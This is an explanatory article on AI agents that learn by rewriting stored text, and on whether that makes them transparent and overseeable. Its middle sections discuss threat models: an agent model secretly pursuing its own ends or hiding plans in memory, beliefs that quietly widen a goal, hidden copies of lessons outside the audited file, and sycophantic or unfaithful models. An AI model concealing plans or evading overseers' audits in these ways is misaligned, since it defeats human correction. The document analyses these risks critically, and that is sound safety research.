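# AI systems that learn by rewriting text instead of weights, and how transparent they are

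## What it means to learn in text while the weights stay fixed

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a company database, reads the results and picks the next step. Some agents improve over time without anyone retraining the model. After a task they write down what they learned, in ordinary language or program code, and they read it back before a later task. Most machine learning stores what is learned in the weights of a neural network, which are numbers, while these agents store it in a text file. Since 2023 this way of learning has moved from research prototypes into commercial products.

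### Models, weights and context

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account for lay readers, describes training as gradually adjusting these numbers from random starting values until the network responds usefully to its input. Developers do this before release and then freeze the weights, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them.

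Besides the weights and some randomness in word choice, only the context shapes the output. The context is all the text the model receives as input for one call: standing instructions, the user's request, documents, and tool results. A model can learn a new task from its context alone, as OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020, but because the weights don't change, it keeps nothing of the task once that text is gone from the context. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes the architecture as stateless and in need of external mechanisms to retain knowledge. If a chatbot seems to remember a user, the software around the model has saved notes in a database and made them available again. Transformer compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison is good, except that in many agents separate software selects which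 notes the model receives.

In December 2025, Letta, a company that sells agent software, gave two reasons for not keeping everything an agent has seen in its context: leading models then accepted at most 200,000 to 1 million tokens, and their reasoning got worse well before that limit. Retraining the model after every task is expensive, and new training tends to overwrite what a network already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. So the agent needs a store outside the model and a way to choose from it.

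### Two update rules

Training changes weights by a rule that in its simplest form reads:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ (theta) stands for all the weights. L is the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient, ∇L, gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step, and the arrow means "replace the old value with the new one". If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. Training repeats this update for all the weights many times.

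Learning in text needs two formulas, one for writing and one for use:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), trajectory, feedback)

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

M(t) is the stored text after t rounds of learning. The trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, with the agent's observations, reasoning and actions, and the feedback is any information received about the outcome, such as a score, an error message or a complaint. U is the update procedure that turns the old text into the new. In the second formula, x is a new task, M(x) is the part of the stored text that the system retrieves for it, and the square brackets join the two into one context. π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is its output. The second formula's notation comes from *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which defines self-evolving agents as ones that accumulate, retrieve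 and exploit past experience without changing the model's parameters (another word for weights).

Neither formula changes θ, but θ still affects what the agent learns. U is usually a request to a language model plus some ordinary code. When the agent's own model writes the lessons, the same frozen weights limit both how well it writes them and how well it reads them. A designer can also have a different, stronger model write the lessons.

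*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into three operations. Writing turns a raw observation into something worth storing. Management merges, generalises or deletes what is already stored. Reading retrieves the information relevant to the next action. U covers writing and management, and M(x) is the result of reading.

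*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through linked professional tasks, uses one rule to describe learning in weights and learning in stored state. An update takes the current weights, the current stored state and some new experience, and returns new weights and a new state. When the model is frozen, only the state changes. The rule is useful because a system may well update both at once.

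In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) match learning in text to learning in weights part by part. The stored text takes the place of the weights, and the outcome of an attempt takes the place of the loss. A written diagnosis of what went wrong replaces the gradient, and an edit to the text replaces the step θ − η∇L. They call the analogy "functional, not formal". A gradient follows from the loss by calculus, but a written diagnosis is a model's interpretation of a log and can be wrong, vague or contradictory.

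### An expense-report agent

Take an invented agent that files expense claims for a company's staff. Its model learned about expense reports in general from public text and knows nothing of this company's rules. Before Monday the stored text has two lines:

> 1. Travel claims go to cost centre 4100.
> 2. The form accepts receipts as PDF files only.

On Monday an employee sends in a hotel receipt for $120. The agent fills in the form and submits it, and the accounting system rejects the claim with the message "amount over 75.00, approval code missing". The trajectory is the log of the receipt, the form fields and the submission, and the rejection is the feedback. In the update step the model reads both and adds a line:

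> 1. Travel claims go to cost centre 4100.
> 2. The form accepts receipts as PDF files only.
> 3. Claims above $75 need an approval code. (Source: claim 17, rejected.)

On Thursday another employee submits a claim for a $210 train ticket. The software places the three lines in the context next to the request, the agent asks the employee's manager for a code and enters it, and the claim goes through. The weights are exactly the same as on Monday. If an operator had deleted line 3 on Wednesday, they would expect Thursday's claim to fail as Monday's did.

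To teach the same rule through the weights, an engineer would collect examples of claims with and without codes and train on them. Training would slightly change a very large number of values, and the rule would not be written out anywhere as it is on line 3. Designers who call text learning transparent have this contrast in mind.

### What the store may hold

Agents keep several kinds of text, and the expense agent could use all of them.

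| Kind | What it holds | In the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A statement about the user or the surroundings | "Travel claims go to cost centre 4100." |
| Raw experience | A trajectory, more or less as it happened | The full log of claim 17 |
| Condensed experience | A lesson that a model distilled from trajectories | "Claims above $75 need an approval code." |
| Instruction | Standing directions for the work | "Check each amount against the known limits before submitting." |
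| Reusable code | A program the agent can run again | A function that requests a code from the manager and enters it |

Researchers distinguish these kinds slightly differently. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates factual memory from experiential memory, which it defines as whatever improves the agent's problem-solving. Zhao and colleagues divide experience into raw and condensed, and in their scheme raw experience comes from successful attempts, while lessons may also come from failures. The kinds also overlap, as in line 3, which originated as a lesson but states a fact about the company.

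An agent can look up information that it hasn't learned. If the company had loaded its expense handbook into a searchable database, the agent would have found the $75 rule there, but the knowledge would have come from whoever wrote the handbook. Engineers call this kind of lookup retrieval-augmented generation. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from agent memory because its sources are typically static, while memory incorporates the results of the agent's own actions, though they acknowledge that newer systems blur the boundary. Notes that an agent makes during a task and discards at the end don't count as learning either, because they don't help with later tasks.

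### Frozen models that learn in numbers

A system can learn without changing the model's weights and still not learn in text. A model first converts each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, but engineers can also feed in vectors directly. In soft prompt tuning, they use gradient descent to find vectors that take the place of a written instruction. The weights stay fixed and everything learned is in the input, yet the tuned vectors need not correspond to any sentence. Vassilyev and colleagues contrast the tiny numerical adjustments of this method with the structured revisions that text allows.

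Latent memory applies the same technique to experience. As *ElasticMem* (2026) describes it, the system turns the words of the request into vectors as usual, then appends memory vectors of the same length, which the model processes as if they were more words. This saves space in the context but makes the memory harder to read. *MemGen* (2025) decoded its system's memory vectors into tokens and found some regularities of structure within groups, but it describes the memory as "machine-native and human-unreadable".

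Small trainable add-ons are a third case. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, developers leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, which hold what the system learns. An agent with a readable notebook may also have a trained component that picks the notes, and *Continual Learning Exam* counts that component as part of the stored state. Neither kind of trained part is text learning in the sense used here. Vectors that only index a text are different, because the model still reads the text itself.

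### From the agents of 2023 to memory files

Three systems from spring 2023 set the pattern for learning in text. One of them, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), had an agent write a short self-critique after a failed attempt and read it before trying again.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, wanted believable characters more than successful workers. They put 25 of them in a simulated small town, all driven by the model behind ChatGPT, and gave each a memory stream: a list of entries, each with a description in plain English, the time of its creation and the time of its last use. Most entries are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The stream soon outgrows the context, so the software scores every entry and passes on the highest-ranked ones that fit. The score is the sum of three parts, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

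- Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the last use, so that an entry untouched for a day keeps about 89 per cent of its value before rescaling.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it creates the entry. Cleaning a room got 2, asking someone out on a date 8.
- Relevance measures how close the entry's vector lies to the vector of the present situation.

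When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the system prompts the model to reflect. The model reads the latest 100 entries and proposes three questions that could be answered from them. The software retrieves entries for each question, and the model infers five insights and cites the numbered entries that support them. An insight such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification" goes back into the stream with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections can build on it, forming trees with observations at the bottom and general statements at the top. Reflections can change behaviour a lot. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, the character Klaus chose a dorm neighbour he kept passing in the corridor if he had only observations, but a fellow researcher if he also had reflections.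 Characters with access to the stream still made errors, and among the most common were failing to retrieve the right entry and embellishing what the entries contained.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the building game Minecraft and stores programs it has written. GPT-4 writes code for a task such as making a stone shovel, the system runs it, and GPT-4 revises it using error messages and game feedback until another instance of GPT-4 judges that the task is done. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task. The system saves code that passes in a skill library, indexed by a vector computed from a short description of what the code does. For a new task, the system drafts a general plan, finds the five programs whose vectors are closest to the plan's, and puts them into the context, where GPT-4 can call them as parts of a larger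 program.

To test whether the library contained what Voyager had learned, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it solved each task in all three attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it took 26 to 36 rounds on average and failed one attempt. The researchers also gave the library to AutoGPT, an unrelated agent that had solved none of the tasks, and it then succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts. Three attempts per task is a small sample, but the improvement in a different agent is fairly direct evidence that at least part of what Voyager had learned was in the files.

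Later systems kept the design and gave the store more structure. Vassilyev and colleagues trace ACE and GEPA back to Reflexion. ACE makes small edits to a playbook of separate rules, and GEPA evolves a population of prompts using written diagnoses. Products followed, with Letta releasing a feature for learning skills from experience in December 2025 and a memory tracked with git, the version-control system programmers use for code, in February 2026. According to Letta, which has an interest in the matter, memory management and skill learning have become central features of its own Letta Code, Claude Code, DeepAgents and OpenClaw.

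*AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, a news report by Shivam from September 2026, adds examples from larger firms. Microsoft's agent service analyses logs for successful patterns, detours and missing steps, and turns them into procedures that state when to use an approach and which checks should follow. Microsoft reported an improvement of about 5 per cent in its own evaluations. Google's Dream-RSI replays old records as a simulator to compare new search strategies without running the agent again.

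### A method without a settled name

Shinn and colleagues called their version verbal reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues used the term in-context lifelong learning. Since then, researchers and companies have added the terms self-evolving agents, experiential learning, context-space learning, reflective context learning, learning in token space, harness-based learning (the harness is the software around the model), non-parametric learning, agent memory and procedural memory. Hu and colleagues complain that loosely defined terms have made the field harder to understand, and that papers on "agent memory" differ drastically in their implementations and assumptions.

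Some of the names also cover systems that change weights. "Continual learning" meant weight updates for decades and now includes text updates too. *Continual Learning Exam* defines "test-time training" as an optimisation step that adapts the model's parameters or an adaptive memory, so the term doesn't mean learning on the job in general. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by saying where the change happens, "in context" or "in weights".

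## The claim that such systems are transparent, and the argument for it

When designers call learning in text transparent, the word covers claims of very different strength.

### What designers claim

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, the paper that introduced ACE, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) list the advantages of adapting an agent through its context instead of its weights. The first is that contexts are "interpretable and explainable for users and developers". They support this with two citations but don't test it, since their experiments measure accuracy, speed and cost. They later suggest that, because people can read the contexts, an operator could remove selected information from the system, such as personal data that privacy law requires a company to erase, or a rule that an expert has found to be wrong. They call this selective unlearning and leave it to future work. Readable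 entries may still be wrong, however, and they also found that the context can do harm when the agent gets no reliable feedback. On a test of labelling terms in financial documents, the model scored 70.7 per cent alone and 67.3 per cent when it updated its context along the way without seeing correct answers.

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) use similar words to make a different point. They argue that the "interpretable nature of language" makes it a richer medium for a language model to learn from than the bare scores used in reinforcement learning (training by reward). For example, a model learns more from a compiler's error message than from a score of 0. This doesn't show that a person could audit what the model learned. They do add that logs of a run help practitioners find the component responsible for an error, and their method records which earlier prompt each new prompt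 descends from.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim in *VeriPhy*, which describes a system of the same name that checks whether computer-generated videos obey physics and match their prompts. The system's language model and measuring tools are frozen. Everything it accumulates goes into a state with three parts: a library of measuring procedures, a library of lessons from past cases, and a store of outside knowledge. Xu and colleagues hold that an agent of this kind should keep everything it has learned in one readable state, so that every improvement is an edit a person can read, keep in a version history and veto. Any change to the state is then a diff, the list of added and deleted lines that programmers use to review code.

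The researchers limit the claim themselves. A verdict that an auditor can replay step by step may still be wrong, because the final fixed rules don't correct errors in the tools and the model that feed them. The lessons summarise the conclusions of VeriPhy's own checks, which nobody has verified independently. Much of the machinery for oversight also isn't in place yet. The design includes a gate that admits a new lesson only if it improves a score on separate cases, but the gate admitted none of the 80 candidate lessons the researchers tried, and they ran their main experiment without it. The tools for human reviewers are also still planned, as is a study of how long reviewers take and how many bad edits they catch.

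Dorsey and Huggins (2026), in *The Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM)*, make a weaker claim. DGMM is a design for a graph memory that links each remembered concept to its parts, its time, its source and the interaction it came from. A query selects part of the graph. An auditor can inspect that part, see which sources contributed to it, and compare it with what the same query selected a month earlier. Dorsey and Huggins call this interpretability "structural rather than procedural". In their example, an internal document says that Project X succeeded, and a later report by an outside analyst says that it was delayed. If asked what happened, the system might answer that the project went well at first and then ran late. If asked about recent risks, it might warn about delivery. The auditor can see which entries were available for each answer, but the design doesn't constrain how the system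 gets from the entries to the answer. Dorsey and Huggins offer an architectural theory and no experiments.

### From stored sentences to safer agents

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave a much fuller argument in 2023, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest. Their subject is the language agent: a language model combined with files that hold the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. Their main example is the simulated town of Park and colleagues. They argue that the rise of such agents makes it much less likely that humanity will lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The part of the argument that concerns transparency has four steps:

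1. The agent's beliefs, desires and plans are sentences in a file.
2. The surrounding program gives each sentence its role. A sentence works as a desire because the program passes it to the model as something to plan for, and the agent then acts on the resulting plan.
3. A reader of the file can therefore find out what the agent wants and what it is about to do, and can explain its actions by reasons, as people explain each other's.
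4. An overseer, or a less capable AI doing the job automatically, can spot an agent that plans to seize power and disable it.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, where Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the program forces the model to use these files. Readable files alone would not make the system transparent, because the model could ignore them, as a person can ignore their own diary.

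Proponents also make two arguments about goals that don't depend on anyone reading the files. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer has to express the goal as a formula and can get the formula wrong. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A system may also learn the wrong goal from a correct formula. Agents trained to open chests with keys, in a world with many chests and few keys, kept collecting keys even when there were more than they could use. Proponents say a language agent avoids both problems because one can simply tell it to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and it will understand that keys are only useful for opening chests.

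This moves the difficulty into the language model. A sentence sets a goal only if the model interprets it as its author intended, and the model learned to interpret sentences through the kind of training that the essay criticises. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite InstructGPT, which explained how to steal without getting caught after OpenAI had trained it to give helpful answers to harmless questions. They also cite models that, after training on human ratings, adjusted their answers to match the views the user seemed likely to hold.

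### Personal and subpersonal processes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a language agent's personal processes, which are its stored beliefs, desires and plans, from its subpersonal ones, which take place in the neural network that produces a plan. They don't claim that the network itself is readable. Humans also have both kinds of process, and we explain what a colleague does by what she wants and believes, without reading her neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may contribute little to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand networks from the inside, but argue that these agents let us avoid that problem and still get behaviour we can explain.

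In the expense agent, line 3 and a written plan to ask the manager for a code both belong to the personal level. The computation that leads from line 3 and a $210 train ticket to that plan is subpersonal. An auditor sees the input and the output, but only experiments can show whether line 3 caused the plan, because that depends on the computation in between.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assert that if one asked GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers would reliably match how it would change the plan in other circumstances, but they report no test of this. They discuss a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models sometimes wrote out reasoning for an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. They reply that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make such errors when they tried to reproduce the result, though they give no figures.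 The first reply is hard to accept for an agent that learns, because its context fills up with things users have told it and conclusions it has drawn itself. A stored line such as "The finance director thinks claim 17 was fine" is the same kind of hint as those in the Turpin study.

### The arithmetic

To put numbers on their argument, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith breaks the catastrophe into propositions and gives each a probability, assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier propositions are true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini revise the estimate twice because they find it hard to say exactly how much their argument should count. In the larger revision, a "very substantial" reduction is 90 per cent and a "moderate" one is 50 per cent. In the smaller revision, these reductions are 50 and 25 per cent.

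| Proposition | Carlsmith | Larger revision | Smaller revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is much harder to build AGI that is unlikely to seek power than to build equally capable AGI that isn't safe in this way | .40 | .04 | .20 |
| 2. Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | .65 | .325 | .49 |
| 3. This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | .40 | .04 | .20 |
| 4. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | .95 | .95 | .95 |
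| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The larger revision divides Carlsmith's result by 200 (10 × 2 × 10), and the smaller one divides it by a little over 5. Elsewhere, the essay gives the overall effect as about one order of magnitude, between the two.

Nearly all of the fall comes from propositions 1 and 3. The probability of proposition 1 falls mainly because people can state goals in words. The probability of proposition 3 falls because people can read plans and stop the agents that made them, which is how transparency affects the result. If only proposition 3 changes, the result is 1.0 per cent in the larger revision and 4.9 per cent in the smaller. If proposition 3 stays at .40 and the other changes stand, the results are 0.5 and 3.7 per cent. Readable plans therefore lower the result by a factor of ten in the larger revision and two in the smaller. Both factors are numerical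 interpretations of the phrase "very substantially" and are not based on observations of any agent.

The way the factors combine is also a problem. The revised figures are meant to allow for the chance that developers build AGI without using language agents. Even if language agents never disempowered anyone and all other systems kept Carlsmith's .40 for proposition 3, the average would fall to .04 only if nine in ten of the dangerous cases involved language agents. But proposition 3 applies only where safe AGI has proved hard to build and some systems seek power. By the essay's own reasoning, those are the cases in which language agents should be rarest, or in which the argument for their safety has already failed. A tenfold cut on top of the one in proposition 1 is therefore hard to justify, and the smaller revision is easier to defend.

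### A model that doesn't know it drives an agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that the model might have goals of its own. They imagine an agent built on a future model, "GPT-10", that is asked to organise a Valentine's Day party and writes a plan that secretly serves other ends. They think this is unlikely for two reasons. First, nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent or how the agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and wouldn't know which answers to give. Second, the model's weights don't change while it runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where the plan "would not be secret".

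A commenter on the essay challenged the first reason. The commenter said that companies already trained their models on people's ratings of fairly long pieces of work, which in effect signals to a model that it will be the basis of an agent, and that they would soon train special versions for autonomous work. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model serving hundreds of thousands of users would have to work out that a particular prompt came from an agent, devise a way to manipulate that agent, and store the plan where it could find it again and no outsider would notice. The commenter replied that the prompt or the training could reveal that the model was running an agent, that manipulation was the ordinary worry about any goal-directed system, and that the plan could be stored in the agent's external memory. In the end Kirk-Giannini retreated to the narrower claim that some ways of building a language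 agent are safer than the alternatives, even if others aren't. The commenter agreed that this was possible but doubted that developers would keep to the safe ways if others worked better or made more money.

The commenter has turned out to be right about the first premise. *Learning What to Change* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for tutoring agents, whose tasks include logging events and updating a stored profile of the student. A model trained this way has practised being an agent with a memory. In ACE, the model has to mark which entries of its playbook helped and which misled it, so the prompt reveals that there is a store. Any agent that learns by reflection faces the same difficulty, because a model can hardly write lessons for later tasks without some indication that there will be later tasks. The premise now holds only as advice to tell the model as little as possible.

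The second premise covers plans that a model makes after deployment, but not dispositions from training, which are present in every call without needing to be written down. A model that tends to give users what they want would approve doubtful expense claims every day without writing anything about this tendency in its notes. An agent can also leave text for itself outside the memory file. The commenter also saw no reason why the memory had to be in readable language, and Kirk-Giannini replied that readable memory was part of what made something a language agent. This reply saves the argument by definition, and it means that the conclusion doesn't apply to agents with latent memory. Even for a file in plain English, "not secret" means only that someone could read it and would understand the words as the model does.

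As a safeguard, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a well-understood model such as GPT-4 grade every plan an agent makes for danger and block those that fail. They also suggest making agents more capable by giving them longer memories, faster reasoning and better tools, while leaving the language model much as it is. On this view, adding memory is one of the safer ways to improve an agent.

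### Beliefs that change what a goal means

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), sees memory as a source of risk. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues that companies have a strong reason to build agents that learn at work, because an employee who could never learn anything new would be of little use in most jobs. Most of what such agents learn, such as which folder a report belongs in, only makes them better at their tasks. But some beliefs change what the agent's goals apply to. Herd gives the example of an agent committed to being helpful, harmless and honest towards people, which thinks the matter over and stores the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. The wording of its values hasn't changed, but it will now act on them very differently.

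The same could happen to the expense agent. Suppose its standing instructions include "Never delay a legitimate claim", and after a busy month it adds a line to its file stating that claims from the sales team are legitimate. An auditor who checks the agent's goals would find the instruction unchanged. The new line is in clear English, but it looks like another fact about the company. To see the danger, the auditor would have to work out how each stored belief affects each goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's overseer looks for bad plans, but the agent may never make one.

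Herd thinks it would be ideal to stop agents from learning such beliefs but doubts that anyone can separate them cleanly from useful ones. His argument covers fine-tuning as well as stored text, though someone might at least find a belief that is stored as text. His evidence is thin, as he admits. He mentions reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly encouraged by its memory feature, but he had not studied them closely or reproduced them. He asks for experiments. Researchers could give a simple agent a memory, put it in a text-based virtual world and watch which beliefs it forms, without waiting for agents to become competent. When a reader commented that most alignment work would stop working with future systems, Herd disagreed because learning agents still have a language model at their core, so aligning that model still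 matters. But he thinks current methods probably leave a gap once agents start learning.

### Five claims in place of one

"Transparent" can mean at least five things here, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A person can understand each entry of the stored text | Zhang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini |
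| Completeness | The stored text contains everything the system has learned since deployment | Xu and colleagues, as a design aim; Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for long-term plans |
| Causal dependence | Behaviour changes when the content of the stored text changes | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in their second step |
| Traceability | A reader can trace each entry to the experience that produced it | Xu and colleagues, Dorsey and Huggins |
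| Correctability | Editing or deleting an entry changes behaviour in the expected way | Zhang and colleagues, for unlearning; Xu and colleagues, for vetoes |

Readability is the easiest to check and guarantees none of the others. If the company raises its limit and an operator changes line 3 from $75 to $500, the agent might still ask for a code for the $210 train ticket, because its model met many such rules in training and asks for approval whenever a sum looks large. The line would then be clear but have no effect. Conversely, a line reading "R17 if > T2, ask M" might steer the agent perfectly even though an auditor couldn't understand it. Readers also need access to the text. In 2025 commenters on Herd's essay wondered whether ChatGPT's new memory stored text or adjusted weights. One of them, gwern, had to infer the answer from the model's behaviour. He later concluded that it retrieved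 text, because its answers showed either full knowledge of something from another conversation or none.

Completeness fails if the agent also stores what it learns somewhere else. When it enters the approval code for a claim, it might type "over 75, code needed" into the accounting system's comment field, and read that comment when it opens the next claim. If an operator deleted line 3 on Wednesday, Thursday's claim would still go through. Line 3 was readable and its source note correctly named claim 17, but the comment held a second copy of the lesson.

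There is a good argument that such systems are traceable. In *Learning What to Change*, a tutoring agent had to explain conditional probability. It read the course material twice, saved an accurate worked example with a self-check handout, and logged a learning event, which automatically updated the record of what the student knew. The content judge gave the handout full marks, but a separate program that checks changes to stored data flagged the update because the student hadn't submitted any work that could justify it. Anyone could read the new entry, and a later lesson might well depend on it, but no evidence of learning supported it. In a second example, two models each logged an event and updated a profile after a student returned to an old programming error. Only the one that had first looked up the student's earlier records passed. An auditor therefore needs the log of the attempt,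 which shows what the model read before writing, as well as the finished entry.

Correctability is the most demanding of the five. Suppose the company drops the $75 rule and the operator deletes line 3, but the agent has already derived another line from it, "Suggest hotels under $75 to avoid delays." The agent would keep steering people to cheap hotels. Pointers from each conclusion to its evidence, like those in Park and colleagues' memory stream, would help the operator find the second line. Strong traceability can also make correction harder. DGMM preserves every source and interaction, even when it merges entries or adds new experience. That helps an auditor trace where a belief came from, but a company legally required to delete someone's data would need a way to erase it, which the design doesn't provide.

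Xu and colleagues measured how much a lesson's effect can differ from what its wording suggests. VeriPhy's lessons, drawn from flaws it had missed in earlier videos, raised the number of flaws it found in other videos from 340 to 375 out of 502. The first eight lessons alone produced the whole gain. All eight were about actions, yet the largest improvement in percentage points was in on-screen text, where VeriPhy found 63 of 73 flaws instead of 53. With all 33 lessons, including one about text, it found 61. Xu and colleagues suggest that the early lessons taught a general habit of splitting a compound requirement into parts that can be checked separately, and the number of physical claims VeriPhy drew from each prompt did rise from 9.5 to 15.1 with those eight lessons. The counts are small, and a difference of two flaws means little. Still, an operator who wanted to change how VeriPhy handles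 on-screen text would naturally start with the lesson about text, and these figures give little reason to expect that editing it would have much effect.

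## How experience is turned into written lessons and instructions

Line 3 of the expense agent's notes was easy to write because the accounting system's rejection included the reason. Feedback is usually less informative. A test fails or a game ends with a score of 0, and the log may contain fifty actions, most of them harmless. A model has to read the log, work out which action caused the failure, and write a sentence that will help next time. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the second step credit assignment, and written lessons most often go wrong there.

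### Reflexion's loop

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three components. The Actor attempts the task, and the Evaluator scores the trajectory. The Self-Reflection model then reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note. The Actor retries the task with the notes in its context, and the loop continues until the Evaluator accepts an attempt. The agent usually keeps one to three notes, dropping the oldest to make room for a new one. The design is still in use, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent with the same loop and a limit of three notes.

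Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent moves between furniture and handles objects. The game reports only whether a task is complete, so the agent was made to give up and write notes on its attempt after it had repeated an action more than three times with the same response, or after 30 actions. With these notes, the agent completed 130 of the tasks within twelve trials. An agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no notes stopped improving after about the sixth trial.

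One example of such a note comes from a task to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, and then went looking for a lamp. It walked to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on "desklamp 1" from there, with no effect. In its reflection the model wrote, "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug," and added that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and completed the task.

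The agent succeeded in the same order it had blamed for its failure, mug first and lamp second. The first attempt had failed because the agent walked away from the lamp. Shinn and colleagues present the reflection as a correct diagnosis, but it most likely helped because its other sentence gave the lamp's location. The note's explanation was wrong even though the note was readable, came from a known trajectory, and was followed by a success.

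Reflections can help an agent more than the log of its attempt alone. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which need facts from several Wikipedia articles, an agent that read a reflection on its last attempt scored 8 percentage points higher than one that only reread the attempt. The benefit depends on the model and the task. StarChat-beta, a small model of the time, solved 26 per cent of a set of programming exercises with or without reflection. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful.

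### Explaining failures that did not happen

A reflection can only be as good as the judgement of success or failure it is based on. For programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues had the agent write its own tests, up to six per problem, and reflect when its program failed them. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80 to 91 per cent on the HumanEval exercises but fell from 80 to 77 per cent on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises.

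Shinn and colleagues attribute the fall to incorrect programs that passed the agent's tests. These made up 16 per cent of the passing programs on MBPP and 1 per cent on HumanEval, and in each case the agent stopped too early. The opposite error, in which a correct program fails the tests, matters more for the notes because the model then explains a bug that doesn't exist. Of the programs that failed the agent's tests, 59 per cent were correct on MBPP and 40 per cent on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider this error less harmful than the first, since the model may recognise that the test is wrong and leave the program unchanged.

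They also tried reflection without any tests, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 30 of them, and the complete method solved 34. The agent that reflected without tests solved only 26, because it couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model asked to find a mistake will report one even when the program is correct.

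In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) also use a model to judge attempts, and they want lessons that carry over to other tasks. After each task, the judge reads the request and the trajectory and labels the attempt a success or a failure, without seeing a correct answer. A model then extracts several items, which describe strategies that worked if the attempt succeeded or pitfalls to avoid if it failed. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer content field. The software adds the items to the store unchanged. For a new task, it finds the past tasks whose vectors are most similar to the new one's and puts their items into the agent's instructions.

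The method raised success rates on WebArena, where agents carry out requests on working websites such as a shop and a forum. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7 to 53.9, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7 to 46.3. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 46.5 per cent with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 per cent when lessons from failures were added. An older method that stores successful routines fell from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent when it was given failures as well.

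Ouyang and colleagues found that 72.7 per cent of the judge's labels on the shopping tasks matched the true outcomes. More than a quarter of the attempts therefore reached the extraction step with the wrong label, and the system could store a failed attempt as a strategy that worked. The researchers then simulated judges of varying accuracy. Success rates were similar when the judge was 70 to 90 per cent accurate, and highest when it was 100 per cent accurate.

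They read this as robustness, which it is. But if the agent performs about equally well with one label in ten wrong and with three in ten wrong, an auditor can learn little from its performance about how many of its lessons rest on a misjudged attempt. Lessons from mislabelled attempts may still contain useful advice, or the agent may make little use of the lessons' content. Finding out which requires an experiment that alters the lessons.

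Comparing several attempts gives the model better evidence. In an extension of the method, the agent attempts the same task five times, and the model looks for what the successful attempts share and the failed ones lack. This raised the success rate of a single attempt on the shopping tasks from 49.7 to 53.0 per cent. If only the attempts that used the search filter succeeded, for example, the filter is a plausible cause. But the attempts will usually differ in other ways too, and the judge still decides which ones count as successes.

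### From single cases to general advice

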